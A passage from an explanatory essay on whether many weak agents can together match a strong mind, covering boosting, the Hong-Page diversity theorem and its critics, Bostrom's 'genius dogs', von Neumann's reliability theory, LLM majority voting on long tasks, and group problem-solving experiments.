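where *B* is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Small differences in skill then produce large differences in output. If a product needs 20 tasks, workers with a skill of 0.99 preserve 82% of its value on average, while workers with a skill of 0.90 preserve only 12%.

Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. This also implies that firms will group workers of similar skill. Suppose two firms have two tasks each, and four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best work together, the products of the skills are 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. If each firm instead hires one worker of each skill level, both products are 0.45, for a total of 0.90.

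This seems to imply that a strong agent should avoid weak partners when, as in Kremer's basic model, each worker is equally skilled at every task. But the person and the dog are weak at different things, so each can take the tasks it does better than the other. Two people with the same strengths and weaknesses, one slightly less capable than the other, would gain much less from working together.

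Not every job follows the O-ring rule. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers provide as much effective labour as one excellent worker. Fruit picking is probably closer to this kind, since one picker's mistakes don't ruin the fruit others pick.

A chain of tasks is also much more likely to succeed if workers can check each step before starting the next. Suppose a job has ten steps and a worker has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The worker gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so ten attempts at the whole job produce a success only about 1% of the time. If a reliable check follows every step and the worker can try each step up to ten times, the chance of finishing is 99%. Both methods allow at most a hundred attempts at single steps, but with checks the worker redoes only the step that failed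 instead of the whole job.

### How a weak learner becomes a strong one

A theorem in computer science shows that many barely competent components can sometimes combine into an extremely accurate whole. The components are rules for sorting things into two classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. A "weak learner" is a program that studies labelled examples and produces a rule slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A "strong learner" can produce rules with as little error as one likes. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one.

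Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that it does, and showed how to build the strong learner. The obvious method is to run the weak learner many times and let the resulting rules vote. Kearns had already given a convincing argument against this. A learner that keeps studying the same kind of examples may keep making the same mistakes, and the vote will then repeat them. Schapire's method, now known as boosting, changes the examples instead:

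1. The weak learner produces a first rule from ordinary examples.
2. It produces a second rule from a selection of examples, half of which the first rule gets right and half of which it gets wrong. The first rule is useless on this selection, so the learner has to find something new.
3. It produces a third rule from examples on which the first two disagree.
4. The three rules vote.

If each rule has an error of at most *a* on its own selection of examples, the error of the vote is at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³. When *a* is 40%, this bound is 35.2%, exactly the error of a majority vote by three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Condorcet had to assume that the voters' errors were independent, but Schapire gets the same improvement by choosing the examples each rule learns from.

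The program can then treat the three rules together as one better rule and repeat the process. Over six rounds, the bound on the error falls from 40% to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 2.8% and 0.24%, with each round cutting it by a larger proportion than the one before. Each round also needs up to three times as many of the original weak rules, so six rounds need up to 729.

The theorem requires the weak learner to beat chance on every possible selection of examples, including the ones that boosting makes deliberately hard. A spam filter that can only look for the word "lottery" may beat chance on ordinary email, but that clue is worthless on the second selection, so boosting fails. Kearns and Valiant found a class of problems that a program can learn weakly but not strongly if it has to beat chance on only one fixed distribution of examples.

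So a component that is right 51% of the time is not necessarily a weak learner in Schapire's sense, because it might answer a few easy questions correctly and guess the rest. Boosting also needs plenty of correctly labeled examples, which requires already having the right answers to many questions of the same kind. These conditions are realistic for sorting email, but much less realistic for a new scientific problem.

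### Does diversity beat ability?

Boosting deliberately creates rules with different weaknesses. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that differences among members can matter enough for a random team to beat a team of the best individuals.

Their main evidence was a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths of up to 12 points, such as 1, 4 and 11. It looked ahead by each of these distances in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a team, each agent continued from where the last one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value.

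In one typical run, the best single agent reached an average value of 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents together reached 93.2, while ten random agents reached 94.7. Over 50 runs, the teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.6 and the random teams averaged 94.5. The best agents tended to have similar steps and got stuck in the same places. With teams of twenty, the random agents' lead shrank to about one point.

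Both teams showed strong synergy, since they far outdid their best members. But the best and worst individuals were only three points apart. Such a small gap hardly allows a fair test of diversity against ability, and the result is poor evidence about teams that mix dogs with people.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem with four assumptions: no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent can always find the best solution, there is one best agent, and whenever one agent is stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it. *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with three agents and four solutions. The table shows which solution each agent reaches from each starting solution.

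| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 and the others about 0.69. From *a*, Solver 1 gets to *b* and stops. Solver 2 can then continue to *c*, and Solver 1 can finish at *d*. Together they always find the best solution, which neither can do alone. Page calls this benefit "superadditivity" in *Making the Difference*, because the combination is more powerful than the separate tools.

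According to the theorem, a large enough random group will, with probability one, outperform an equally large group of the best agents from an even larger pool. Page later described the claim that diversity trumps ability as true "just as 1+1 = 2 is true", and suggested that employers consider it when hiring.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because agents may then move the group back and forth between them endlessly. If ties are ruled out, the assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together will succeed and that the best agent alone sometimes will not.

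Thompson illustrates the rest of the proof with six agents and a die, where each roll picks an agent. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six agents at least once. But the 50 best agents from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best agent. In the theorem, copies get stuck exactly where the original does, so the 50 copies do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a whole team, including its best member, with that member alone. It doesn't help an employer choose among real applicants, who aren't copies of one another.

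The assumption about copies is also odd because it implies, as Romaniega remarks, that a million Einsteins could do no more than one. Real people in such a group would divide the work or take over from tired colleagues. Copies of a language model don't fit the assumption either, since they can give different answers to the same question.

Thompson reran the simulation too. Teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the typical random team, though they should have done better if diversity made the random teams successful. Thompson concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades. Kuehn and Singer have since published rejoinders, and Singer argues that diversity, not randomness, explains the result. Hong and Page's measure only counts how often two agents' steps differ, so it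 may miss the kind of diversity that matters, which is whether one agent can move on from where another gets stuck.

Another weakness is that each point's value is random and independent of its neighbours' values. There is little reason to expect steps that work well on one circle to work well on the next, so success on one circle is hard to call expertise. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, a 2019 article in *Philosophy of Science*, reports that teams of the best agents come out ahead on smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values.

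The same article reports that diverse teams can regain the lead when there are more kinds of agent to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that their models can't reliably show when.

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends a more modest reading, that Hong and Page's model shows the best team is not by definition made up of the best individuals. A coach picking a relay team will naturally choose the fastest runners, but the same approach need not work for every kind of team. Thompson's criticism does not refute this claim, and Romaniega's example with three solvers is enough to prove it.

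Whether diversity or individual ability matters more depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a 2012 simulation study, cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more when groups estimated quantities, while ability tended to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. This makes sense because averaging can cancel opposite errors in two people's estimates of a pig's weight, even if neither knows much about pigs, but it can't turn two wrong proofs into a right one.

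For hard problems, Hong and Page's most important assumption is that somebody in the group can always improve a solution that the others are stuck on. A team of specialists may come close to meeting this assumption, but a group in which nobody can take even the first step doesn't meet it, however diverse its members are.

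## Could dogs be organised into a genius?

Neither voting nor diversity can help a pack of dogs solve an algebra problem, because no dog can take the first step. But in *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argued that twenty poodles could together perform at the level of a genius if they carried out the right program.

A trainer first teaches the poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which Bostrom expected to take a few months. Engineers then "upload" the dogs by copying their brains into a simulation on a gigantic computer. In the simulation, the dogs run back and forth along a tape of symbols and follow simple instructions, which are at the tape's edge so the dogs don't have to remember them. A dog will eventually get bored and make mistakes, but all twenty are unlikely to get bored at once, so the computer accepts the most common response.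 It gives a simulated electric shock to any dog that responded differently. The tape holds a program for general intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

### Why such simple steps are enough

The training turns the dogs into a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules. The rules determine what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves and what it does next.

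Adding one to a binary number takes only two rules. The machine starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve). A dog that followed these rules would add correctly without knowing what a number is.

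Turing proved that one such machine can imitate all the others. This universal machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. Some universal machines have only about two dozen rules. Once the dogs had learned those rules, they could switch from adding numbers to playing chess with a new tape and no new training.

Bostrom's argument also assumes that a computer could in principle do whatever a genius's brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose disputes this, and Bostrom simply assumed Penrose was wrong. If the assumption holds, some program reproduces a genius's answers, and dogs with enough tape and time could run it. But the argument doesn't provide a method for writing that program.

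Bostrom guessed that a general program for intelligence could be short enough for a person to memorise, perhaps a simple network design with a few learning rules such as backpropagation, which developers now use to train language models. The guess has held up fairly well, since the instructions for training a model are tiny compared with its billions of parameters. But the instructions produce nothing useful until a computer has applied them to an enormous amount of text, and the dogs would have to do that work too.

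### A very fast dog

Running a dog's mind faster would not supply the program needed for genius. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently thought not. He used the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ from us more profoundly.

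The researcher Anders Sandberg (1997) gave Bostrom much the same answer in *Re: Genius dogs*. He wrote that speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time but doesn't improve its solutions, and that an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

Bostrom's conclusion is compatible with this because his dogs follow instructions, whereas Vinge's dog spends its thousand years thinking as dogs normally do. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if somebody "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. But the rewiring, like the program on the tape, would have to come from someone who knew what to change.

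In another reply on the mailing list, Hara Ra (1997) quotes Hal Finney, who similarly thought that an average person would never come up with general relativity, however long they worked on it. This is harder to judge than the claim about dogs, because a person with unlimited time could read, take notes and learn mathematics. They could certainly follow the steps of a program that derived the theory, though they might not understand the result.

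### The intelligence is in the program

The kennel's ability comes from the program. If we replaced the poodles with pigeons, professors or electrical switches that responded to the lights in the same way, the output would be identical. If we kept the poodles but gave them a program for noughts and crosses, they would play noughts and crosses. A dog that used its own judgement would get a shock, and the kennel doesn't use the dogs' sense of smell, memory of places or skill at reading people.

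So the example shows that a strong mind can run on parts that need no more intelligence than a switch, not that dog-level intelligence adds up to human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky (1997) made this objection within hours in a reply to Bostrom, arguing that the intelligence lies in the program, whether a human, a dog or a robot carries it out.

Sandberg compared the dogs to neurons, which aren't intelligent either. The comparison partly supports Bostrom, because a single neuron can do far less than a dog, yet billions of them make up a person. Components therefore don't need a minimum level of intelligence. But evolution and learning had to arrange those neurons, and having more of them isn't enough to produce a scientific theory, since pilot whales have more cortical neurons than people and have never produced one.

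Sandberg and Yudkowsky also linked the kennel to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters he can't read. Other people push questions under the door, and he follows the rules to send out answers as good as a native speaker's. He concludes that a program can't produce understanding, since he has followed one perfectly and still doesn't understand Chinese.

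The "systems reply" is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that his head would contain two minds, only one of which understands Chinese.

Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because Searle accepts that the room gives good answers. If the kennel produced a correct new theory of physics, the theory would be just as useful whether or not anything in the kennel understood it. Neither side thinks Searle's own intelligence explains the quality of the Chinese answers, which depends on the rules and therefore on whoever wrote them.

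### How slow would the kennel be?

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) roughly estimated that the human nervous system has about 10^13 basic parts, counting the connections between neurons, and that each acts about ten times a second. That makes about 10^14 events per second.

If the living poodles needed one second for each operation, and one operation were enough to simulate one event, they would take 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years, to simulate one second of a genius's thought. A Turing machine also has to move along the tape square by square to find what it needs. If that raised the number of operations to 1,000 per event, simulating a second of thought would take about 3 billion years.

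Bostrom avoided this problem by imagining the dogs simulated on a very fast computer. To keep up with a human genius, the computer would have to run them at least 10^14 times faster than real dogs. Twenty dogs have about 10.6 billion cortical neurons, or 70% as many as one person. If the computation needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of cortical neurons, the same computer could run about 70 trillion people at normal speed.

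Hara Ra jokingly proposed a faster arrangement. Dogs running between dishes of food would represent nerve impulses, and the amount of food in each dish would represent the strength of a connection. With one dog for each of the 10^13 parts, all acting once a second, a second of thought would take ten seconds. But this would need about ten thousand times as many dogs as exist.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

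Bostrom's majority rule deals with the problem that a single mistake can make a long calculation fail. Von Neumann worked out the mathematics of this problem in lectures published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if every component sometimes gave the wrong output.

One method is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority of their outputs. The component that takes the majority can also fail. If its chance of failing is ε and each copy has an independent chance η of being wrong, then

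new chance of error = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If ε is 8% and the machine repeats this at every stage, the chance of error settles at about 11%, however many stages there are. If ε is more than one in six, the chance of error approaches 50%, and the output becomes no better than a coin toss.

This method is impractical for long calculations because each further step roughly triples the number of components. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76. Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing every wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. The signal means "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra components shuffle the wires and bring more of them into agreement with the majority.

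The second method works only if each component fails less than about 1.07% of the time. These are von Neumann's results for components that fail 0.5% of the time, with a later editor's corrections:

| Wires in each bundle | Chance that an operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10^18 |

Doubling the bundle from 5,000 to 10,000 wires makes failure about 20,000 times rarer. Extreme reliability therefore needs only moderately more wires than ordinary reliability. Von Neumann calculated that a brain with bundles of about 28,000 wires could go 10,000 years between serious errors.

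The same effect would help Bostrom's dogs. Suppose that each dog responds wrongly 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that a second of thought takes 10^14 operations. Twenty dogs would fail to produce a correct majority about a million times per second of thought. With 41 dogs, this would happen about once every three and a half minutes of thought.

All these figures assume that components fail independently and at a constant rate, which von Neumann called unrealistic. If the dogs all get bored by the same long run of symbols, a larger pack will help much less. The shocks could even make things worse, because they punish the dogs that were right whenever the majority is wrong. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the theory of neural networks, recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because, to get acceptable reliability,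 he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

Von Neumann's procedure begins with designing the machine as though its components were perfect. The extra components protect that design from errors, but they can't improve a bad design or supply a missing one.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built something close to Bostrom's kennel out of calls to a language model. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, and 20 disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out every move usually failed beyond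 five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. In each call, the model received the rules, the current position and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the resulting position. They threw away answers longer than 750 tokens (words or word fragments) or in the wrong format, because these were often signs of confusion. For each move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

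If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes gives

chance of a correct decision = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The table shows the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right if errors are independent.

| Required lead | Each answer 99% reliable | Each answer 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real contest) | almost 0% | almost 0% |
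| 2 votes | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | almost 100% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to *s* × ln *s*. A task of a million steps therefore needs about 2,000 times as many calls as a task of a thousand steps. The number stays this low only if each call handles a small piece of the task. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each one right 99% of the time, only about one call in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and voting would take too many calls to be practical.

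The method also requires each component to be right more often than it makes any particular mistake. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested five-way voting on small language models. The worst case was a compressed model with half a billion parameters. On 7% of competition mathematics problems, its single most likely answer was right but the vote was wrong.

Even GPT-4.1 mini's errors were not entirely random. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced such repeated mistakes, but Meyerson and colleagues think other tasks may need stronger measures, such as rewording the question for each call.

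People put a complete strategy for the puzzle in every prompt. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. People also chose the size of the steps and wrote the program that passed each position to the next model call. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to test the ability to carry out a plan separately from the ability to think of one. They note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves.

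Finding a legal move from written instructions requires more ability than pushing with a paw when a light comes on, so these components contributed something. But a few lines of ordinary code could make the same moves faster, more cheaply and without voting. The experiment is good evidence that unreliable components can carry out a very long plan, but weak evidence that they can do anything their designers don't already know how to do.

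### Who divides up the task?

Dividing the work well can make weak components look much more capable than they are. In *Decompose, Don't Expand*, Gowda (2026) tested nine language models on written requests to edit a 3D scene. Each request required finding the right objects, choosing an operation and filling in its details. At first the models did all of this themselves. The smallest, with about half a billion parameters, scored 27% overall, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89%.

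Gowda then had ordinary code find the objects and choose the operation wherever the request was clear. The smallest model's score rose to 85% and Fable's to 90%. The smallest model's score for finding objects rose from 5% to 91%, but only because the code now did that step. The code didn't help with naming unlabelled objects, where the smallest model stayed at 67% and Fable at 100%, though the test had only nine such items. The code also relied on labels that people had already given to the objects.

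When nobody has worked out the steps, a model can try to do so. Meyerson and colleagues made a start by having GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems. In some calls, the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals. The system repeated this until the pieces were simple enough to solve. With enough votes, it solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model had to find a way to split each problem, but people already know several good ways to do this for multiplication.

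*PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system for a task closer to ordinary work, checking whether comments in reviews of scientific papers are accurate. A language model splits each comment into separate claims, and a cheaper model checks them against the paper. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, four cheap models scored 50 to 57 when they judged whole comments. When they checked the separate claims, they came within one point of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judging whole comments. Much cheaper language models could also do the splitting. However, a comment about a paper is much easier to split into parts than an unsolved problem.

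The best way to divide a task depends on who will do the parts, because a logically correct plan can still include steps that are too hard for them. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trained a system to set intermediate goals for a second system, which writes short programs from examples of what they should do. Even when the second system received correct goals, it solved only 80% of the longer tasks in one collection and 51% in another. The trained system's goals worked on some tasks where the correct goals had failed, about 60 out of 2,000 in the first collection and about 110 out of 2,000 in the second, but the correct goals led to considerably more solutions overall.

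Dividing a task further does not always help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, warns that the guidance in an elaborate plan can fail to fit what a step turns out to need. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tested models that call copies of themselves on parts of a problem. When the copies could make further copies, one model spent more than 12 minutes on a question about which of two labels was more common, then failed to give its answer in the required form.

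Mistakes also spread from one part to the next. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of sales tax, where classifying a product wrongly can lead to errors about the country, the rate and exemptions. Voting on the later steps won't correct this, because every voter starts from the same wrong classification. Some work may have no suitable small steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) mentions open-ended writing, planning without checks along the way, and tasks where nobody can say whether an individual step is correct.

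Weak components are also worse at planning. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that automatic decomposition is less reliable for weaker models. A group of weak models may therefore need a stronger model, or a person, to divide the task into steps they can manage.

Some AI agents now divide up problems in research mathematics, where nobody knows beforehand which steps will lead to a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a proposed strategy into a list of subproblems and notes which depend on which. Other agents can then work on the independent ones at the same time. The first agent is instructed to choose mathematically meaningful subproblems and avoid tiny steps, which is almost the opposite of the approach that worked for the Towers of Hanoi. Each subproblem still needs a capable mathematician, so an agent that could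 only follow a rule for the next move would be no use.

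## Do groups of animals or people outthink their best member?

Bostrom's poodles needed an outsider to write their program, and people planned most of the work for the language models that solved the Towers of Hanoi. Ant colonies, juries and research teams usually have no outside planner. To find out what a group gains from its own members' efforts, researchers give the same problem to individuals and to groups of similar individuals. Groups commonly beat their average member (weak synergy), but groups that beat their best member (strong synergy) are harder to find, and many experiments don't test for them.

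### Ants and people carry the same load

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) tested ants and people on moving an awkward load through narrow openings. Few tasks allow a fair contest between one animal and eighty, but this one does because ants and people are both good at carrying large objects together, and experimenters can build the same puzzle at any size.

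The load was T-shaped, and the arena had three chambers with narrow slits between them. The obvious move, pushing the T's long end straight into the first slit, doesn't work. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns. The team made versions of the puzzle for one ant, about seven ants and about 80, and for one person, six to nine people and 26, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The ants mistook the load for food and tried to drag it to their nest. Some groups of people could talk, but others had to avoid speech and gestures and hide their faces with masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants did.

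Giancotti gives approximate success rates in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. Very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of seven solved it about half the time, and groups of 80 always did when given enough time. People working alone solved it in under 13 attempts about 60% of the time. Groups that could talk did so about 75% of the time, and silent groups only about 17%. People did better than ants on average, though the best ants beat the worst people.

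A computer model with two simple rules closely reproduced the ants' results. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds. After that, it tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. When 80 ants are pulling, a few newcomers can't turn the load, so it keeps going, slides along any wall it hits and often finds the opening. With only a few ants, the load wanders at random and gets stuck in dead ends. Dreyer and colleagues describe the large group's persistence as a short-term memory that emerges even though no single ant grasps the whole puzzle.

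The ants therefore gained an ability without an outside planner, although the rules they followed had already evolved by natural selection. Those rules are a fixed method for getting a load past obstacles, so the result doesn't suggest that a larger group of ants would be better at other kinds of problem. It also doesn't show that the group beat its best member, because if one ant in twenty could solve the puzzle alone, 80 ants working separately would include at least one success 98% of the time.

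By the same arithmetic, if each person has an independent 60% chance of solving the puzzle, even a group of six will include someone who could solve it alone 99.6% of the time. The groups that talked succeeded only 75% of the time, so they must often have failed to follow such a person. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* confirms that these groups did about as well as their average member and worse than their best.

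Silent groups did worse because they agreed too quickly. A few people started pulling, and the rest soon joined in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own plan for the one they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious but wrong move. People at the edge of a large load may also have had a poor view of the arena. Talking let groups argue for a less obvious route, but it also slowed them down.

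Experiments on other animals can avoid the problem of the missing best member by comparing real groups with "virtual" ones, which pool the scores of animals tested alone. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets*, a study of small monkeys, found that real groups solved more problems than virtual ones, and solved them faster, mainly because the animals kept trying for longer, especially after a companion had found the solution. This persistence mostly helps animals do what at least one of them can already do.

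### Puzzles that nobody solves alone

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. In the second, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries. The third was the Towers of Hanoi with only three disks.

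Lorge and Solomon (1955) reanalysed the results in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asking how often a group would succeed if it needed only one member who could solve the puzzle alone.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Expected if one able member is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 14% | 60% | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% | 60% | 0% |
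| Towers of Hanoi | 10% | 40% | 33% |

Having an able member explains most of the groups' advantage on the first and third puzzles. But three of the five groups solved the second puzzle, which none of the 21 individuals solved.

Lorge and Solomon explain how this could happen without any special group intelligence. Suppose a puzzle has two stages. For example, in the first puzzle somebody must realise that a boat with room for three should take only one couple, and the rest is repetitive. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, then 61% of random groups of four can solve the puzzle. In 13% of groups, no member could solve it alone, but one can do the first stage and another can do the second. This is the same kind of strong synergy as the person and dog in the avalanche, though here the members are all students from one class.

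Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to match Shaw's result, so the match is not independent evidence. Their explanation also fits the missionaries puzzle less well. To match that result, they assumed that 20% of people could solve the puzzle alone, which would make the chance of all 21 individuals failing less than 1%. Shaw's samples were also tiny. Two groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so all of the groups' advantage comes from three groups. The experiment makes strong synergy plausible but can't show how often it happens.

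Shaw's records do show that groups help catch mistakes, which people often see more easily in others' work than in their own. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the first puzzle wrong, but none of the groups did. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that, on two later problems, most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and usually somebody other than the proposer rejected them.

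### When the right answer wins

A much larger experiment by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues supports strong synergy. They asked 760 students to work out which of ten numbers each of the letters A to J stood for, in as few trials as possible. Fischetti, in *Better Than Individuals*, reports that groups of three, four and five did better than the best of an equal number of people working separately. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

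This task suits groups because its answers are demonstrable. In Laughlin's account, that requires members to share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and to have enough information. Members who are wrong must also be able to recognise a right answer, and whoever has it must be able and willing to explain it. A student who has found part of the code can show the others why it must be right.

A group gains less when a right answer needs more members' support to be accepted. Suppose each member of a group of five has an independent 30% chance of finding the answer. If one correct member can convince the rest, which psychologists call "truth wins", the group succeeds 83% of the time. If a correct member needs an ally who also found the answer, which they call "truth-supported wins", the group succeeds 47% of the time. If the answer needs a majority, the group succeeds only 16% of the time,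 less than the 30% it would get by picking a member at random. Mathematical puzzles with a sudden insight come closest to "truth wins". When the answer is harder to prove, a correct member often needs an ally.

Whether a group beats an individual can depend more on the task than on the people. In a 1938 study that AI Impacts describes, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Anyone solving a crossword can check whether a word fits the clue and the grid, but the words in a new crossword must all fit together, so each person's choices restrict everyone else's. In a 1952 study of the game Twenty Questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

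If an answer is hard to demonstrate, a group can still do well by following whoever knows most, but it has to identify that person, which the people moving the T often failed to do. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that confident people have more influence on group decisions. This helps if the more confident people also know more. In experiments, pairs did better than one person alone when both people communicated their confidence accurately, but overconfident pairs made more errors together. A group can improve its judgement by keeping records of who was right before, but a new team facing a new problem has none.

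### Is there an IQ for groups?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have a general intelligence factor like the *g* psychologists find in individuals. Forty groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. A second study used 152 groups of two to five people.

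Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. One statistical factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. It also predicted how well the groups in the first study played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and the smartest member's intelligence (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if nobody dominated the conversation.

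The figure of 43% sounds more impressive than it is. If *k* tasks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share of the variation that the largest factor accounts for is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

The five tasks in the first study had an average correlation of 0.28, which gives 42%. Five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, and ten tasks with the same average correlation would give only 35%. A method that leaves out variation specific to single tasks reduced the figures in the two studies to 31% and 35%.

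Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the factor. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation across a wide range of tasks. In three studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2016) found that the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

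Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, collected 14 studies and found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the factor *c* had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. On average, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task, half the original figure. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 in the few studies that measured it, but three earlier reviews of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28. On that evidence, testing a group predicts its performance little better than testing its members does.

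The original team has defended its idea. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to Credé and Howardson, and Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How well members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the data came only from studies that used the original team's own online tests. In their own experiment with 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. Blanchard and colleagues cite further work in which the single factor appeared only on tasks with a clear method and one correct answer.

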